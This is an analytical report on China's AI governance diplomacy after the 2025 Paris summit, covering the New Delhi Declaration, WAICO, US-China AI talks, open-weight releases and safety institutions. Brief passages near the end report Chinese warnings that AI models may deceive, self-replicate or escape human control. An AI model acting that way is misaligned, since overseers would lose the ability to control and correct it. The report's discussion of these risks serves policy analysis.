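The formal split that began in Paris lasted a year. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration from India's February 2026 AI Impact Summit, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported an initial count of 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

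The text had become much easier for Washington to accept. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), the version that EU governments received three days before the summit opened, does not mention the UN, human rights, gender or market concentration. In it, the participants "take note of" a series of voluntary platforms and playbooks, and they favour "industry-led voluntary measures" on security. The sentence on secure AI that Daily Sabah quoted from the declaration appears word for word in this draft, so the final text was probably much the same.

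China thus endorsed one declaration that relied on the UN and another that left it out, so its signature on either is weak evidence of what it wants from AI governance. The comparison also casts doubt on the reasons Britain gave for not signing in Paris. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although the draft is no clearer on global governance than the Paris statement and has nothing on national security as such. The most likely explanation is that American participation mattered more to the British government than it admitted in 2025.

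Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China in New Delhi and addressed the plenary session on 19 February. His remarks, as summarised by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, I-AIIG (2026), were very close to Zhang's. Like Zhang, he described AI as a key driving force of technological revolution and referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative and a community with a shared future for mankind. He was more specific on one point, promising to work with other countries to carry out the UN resolution on capacity-building. There is also firmer evidence of Chinese input into the documents than there was for Paris, since Liang Zheng, the institute's vice dean, sat on one of the summit's working groups and made detailed recommendations on the final texts.

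A vice minister led the delegation to New Delhi, as one had to Bletchley, so the higher rank that impressed observers in Paris did not last. Timing and diplomatic relations may explain the change. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, running from 16 to 20 February according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Relations with India were also only beginning to thaw, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* (2025) treated the invitation as a sign of easing ties. Even so, the lower rank in New Delhi weakens the case that Zhang's presence in Paris showed a lasting Chinese bid to lead these summits.

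The shared declaration did little to bring Washington and Beijing together. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI at the summit and urged countries to build their own systems on American technology. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains that Nolan describes as an effort to counter Chinese AI.

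## Whether China acted on its offers after Paris

By December 2026 China had founded an international organisation for AI, and Chinese companies had given away some of the world's most capable models. China had done less on security, where much of the change was that officials and Party writers talked more bluntly about danger. Nothing on record ties any of this to Zhang's speech. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a keynote to that year's World AI Conference, lists China's contributions to AI governance since the 2023 Initiative and does not mention Paris. Zhang's offers and China's later conduct both follow from an existing policy, so that conduct is evidence of whether China kept to the policy, but not of whether the speech changed anything.

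### Global governance

China took its first big step at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported.

The Action Plan has 13 proposals and is far more specific about safety than the summaries of Zhang's speech. It includes shared platforms for safety tests whose results countries would accept from one another, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and safety guidelines for open-source communities. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference welcomed these ideas but noted two weaknesses: the plan was issued under the conference's name and not directly by the central government, and nobody had publicly identified a government body to carry it out.

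The drafters also wanted the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI governance to start early. The General Assembly set the terms for both a month later, and the Dialogue held its first session in July 2026, according to the Greek international law professor Magliveras (2026). But both originated in the Global Digital Compact, so China can claim only part of the credit.

The proposed organisation, now called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), made more progress. By July 2025 its headquarters were tentatively planned for Shanghai, though it had no timetable. Its three stated goals were deeper cooperation on innovation, inclusive development, and coordinated governance to make AI beneficial. Zhang had asked for nearly the same things in Paris. This is the closest match between the speech and a later Chinese project, but Chinese officials use these phrases so often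 that the similarity is weak evidence of where the project came from.

A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

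*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists all 37 countries. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no EU member. Britain, South Korea, France and India, which hosted the four AI summits, are missing. So is Thailand, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference the day after the signing. Zhang had addressed his offer in Paris to the whole world, but the countries that took up this version are mostly developing ones.

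Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI and is open to every state, without entry criteria. Its tasks include:

- matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it;
- capacity-building;
- aligning national strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- joint work on an open-source ecosystem.

A Council of all members makes decisions by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. A Secretariat carries them out. Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council can also accept money from companies and individuals. A member can leave with a year's notice.

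The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. Magliveras points out that this lets WAICO start quickly but could leave it very small. With three members, two would make a quorum, and the organisation would in practice be a bilateral arrangement. There is no known announcement of three ratifications. SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership after the August total of 37 was known. According to Xinhua, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was still welcoming business leaders' support for WAICO's "development" on 13 October, when he met a Tsinghua advisory board chaired by Tim Cook. WAICO has a treaty, a host city and many signatories, but it has not yet shown that it can benefit those countries.

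Opinions differ on how WAICO would affect the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Magliveras, who is less comfortable with it, thinks UN talks are unlikely to produce binding rules on AI, and that if WAICO wrote such rules, the UN would find it hard to leave them out of its own work. SESEC asks whether members with little technology of their own will end up adopting Chinese standards. The voting rules Magliveras describes offer some protection because they give China no veto, but they would not help much if China were the only member able to draft the standards.

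Xi opened the conference the day after the signing. Li had opened it in 2024 and 2025, and no official of that rank had attended before 2024. China had sent only a vice minister to New Delhi five months earlier, so it seems to have reserved its most senior officials for its own conference rather than the travelling summits. Xi asked for a governance framework based on consensus "at an early date" and for recognition of the UN's "important role". Ding had gone further in Davos, where he wanted the UN at the centre. Xi's weaker wording may be accidental, but it suited a country that had just founded its own organisation.

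### Talks with Washington

In Paris, China and the United States criticised each other without speaking directly. But during Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Guo Jiakun of China's foreign ministry announced this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The talks then became part of the trade negotiations. In September a commerce ministry spokesperson said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, as an earlier round had been handled more by diplomats and scientists. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance saw a practical reason for the change, since the trade teams meet often and reliably.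 It also expected the talks to drift towards trade questions such as export controls.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments also agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The American side announced much the same. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), said the summit produced no major breakthroughs but some experts thought such working-level steps were important.

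Two months later, the channel still lacked basic details. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it should let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), no public document specifies who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what the other side should do after a warning. The two governments also used different names for the talks, which the White House called a dialogue on "super intelligence". As of 17 November, they had not announced a date for that month's round.

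This part of China's diplomacy nevertheless comes closest to what Fu Ying asked for in Paris, which was cooperation between the two countries most able to cause a disaster. It needed American consent, which the United States was not willing to give in February 2025, so the delay is weak evidence of whether China meant its offer.

### Sharing achievements

China has the most to show on this offer, but most of it is the work of companies. In the summer of 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), for anyone to download. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called it the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters. The article presented the model as one member of a "China team" and as part of China's contribution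 to governing AI.

Moonshot followed it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. On 3 December the new model led all open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent. Removing dangerous skills before release is one of the few safeguards available to a developer that publishes its weights, but in this case most of the skill remained.

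Some American companies also took up the offer. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor were using Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs called this a security risk and said that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Vance had warned other countries about this kind of dependence, but some American firms had apparently decided that the benefits justified it.

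Other Chinese companies withheld their best models. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the same month without releasing the weights. Alibaba said the model rivals the leading American ones. Neither Moonshot's decision nor Alibaba's is a good guide to state policy, because companies have commercial reasons to publish a model, such as winning users abroad, or to withhold it, such as protecting sales of access. If Moonshot's release is credited to Beijing because Global Times calls the company part of a national team, Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights should be attributed to Beijing too.

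State policy is easier to see in the export controls that China proposed on 16 October 2026. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) sets out the draft:

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Controlled |
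| Using a model through a website, app or programming interface | Not controlled |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim of its new rules was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

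The exemption is evidence that Beijing wants open releases to continue. But even a simplified licence requires the state's permission, which it could withhold for a model it thought too valuable or too dangerous. The draft also weakens China's complaint about American controls, because China was drawing up its own restrictions in October, after Xi had objected in July to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

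The US government disputes that all these achievements were China's to share. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict using it to build a competitor.

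In talks that July, before the agencies made their accusation, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is one, but that defence doesn't address the terms of use. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has a motive to exaggerate distillation's role, and people close to the developers have a motive to play it down. Even if the American account is right, anyone abroad can still download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

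The state's own contribution is more modest. In his keynote Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional groups (including the African Union and the Arab League), and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries. These are the first promises in this account with numbers that can be checked later. But the training comes to a thousand places a year for the whole developing world, and his pledges include no chips, computing power or money, which many poorer countries lack most.

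### Safeguarding security

Chinese institutions launched the country's most visible safety initiative, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), at a side event in Paris on 11 February 2025, the day after Zhang spoke. They described it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, trace the association to years of lobbying by Chinese experts, so it can't have been a response to Zhang's speech.

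CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a government-linked research academy for information technology. Its leading figures include Fu Ying and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Tsinghua is at the centre of the network, and the listed phone number is Tsinghua's. The oddest member is CCID, an industrial development centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which has little history in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent industry.

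The British and American institutes test advanced models themselves. Although some of CnAISDA's members run their own tests, Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA itself would. They concluded that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it mostly to take part in international discussions. They proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home.

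The result was mixed. CnAISDA organised the conference's first plenary session on safety, where the head of CAICT warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An official from China's economic planning agency said publicly that institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government", which no official had confirmed before. The session also produced an updated set of voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 companies, up from 17. According to Concordia AI, the new commitments include preventing risks in "frontier fields" but don't define those fields, omit an earlier mention of AI agents, and come with rather generic accounts of what companies do in practice.

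Some members did more detailed work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI co-wrote a framework for managing severe risks, with warning signs for dangers such as biological weapons, deception by models and self-replication. A companion report applied it to 18 leading models. This is serious safety research by any country's standards, but the framework is voluntary for developers.

Official language changed more. At that conference Zheng Nanning, an engineer who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that AI systems that control their own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". A year later Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures to "forestall loss of control".

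In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

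Publication in *Qiushi* suggests that the Party is willing to have its officials read and repeat the argument, but it does not oblige laboratories to do anything. On 3 November, the planning agency came closer to imposing an obligation when it said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). If those standards include compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, China will have done much more to safeguard security than it has so far.

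### Zhang in Chengdu

Zhang addressed APEC's digital and AI ministers in Chengdu on 23 July 2026. He repeated his general offer from Paris to work with others on AI and improve its global governance, and promised greater benefits for people in the region. By Xinhua's account, he listed things that China would do, whereas in Paris he had mostly said what the international community should do.

Open source was the clearest addition. Zhang also promised joint work on standards and rules, construction of digital and AI infrastructure, and the "secure, orderly, and efficient" flow of data. These promises are closer to an industry minister's daily work than anything in the reports from Paris, and they suit a meeting about digital trade and technology.

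Zhang's new material in Chengdu came largely from Xi's keynote six days earlier. Several lines follow it almost word for word, including the call for coordination on "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". Xi had also urged countries to encourage open source, so Zhang's explicit support for it shows that he was following the president's latest speech. It is not evidence of what he had meant in Paris by sharing achievements.

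He did not follow all of it, at least in Xinhua's English summary. One of Xi's four main points was about risk and human control, but the Chengdu summary mentions security only in the phrase about data. The summary also doesn't mention WAICO, which China had founded a week earlier. This may be because several APEC members, including the United States, had not signed the agreement.
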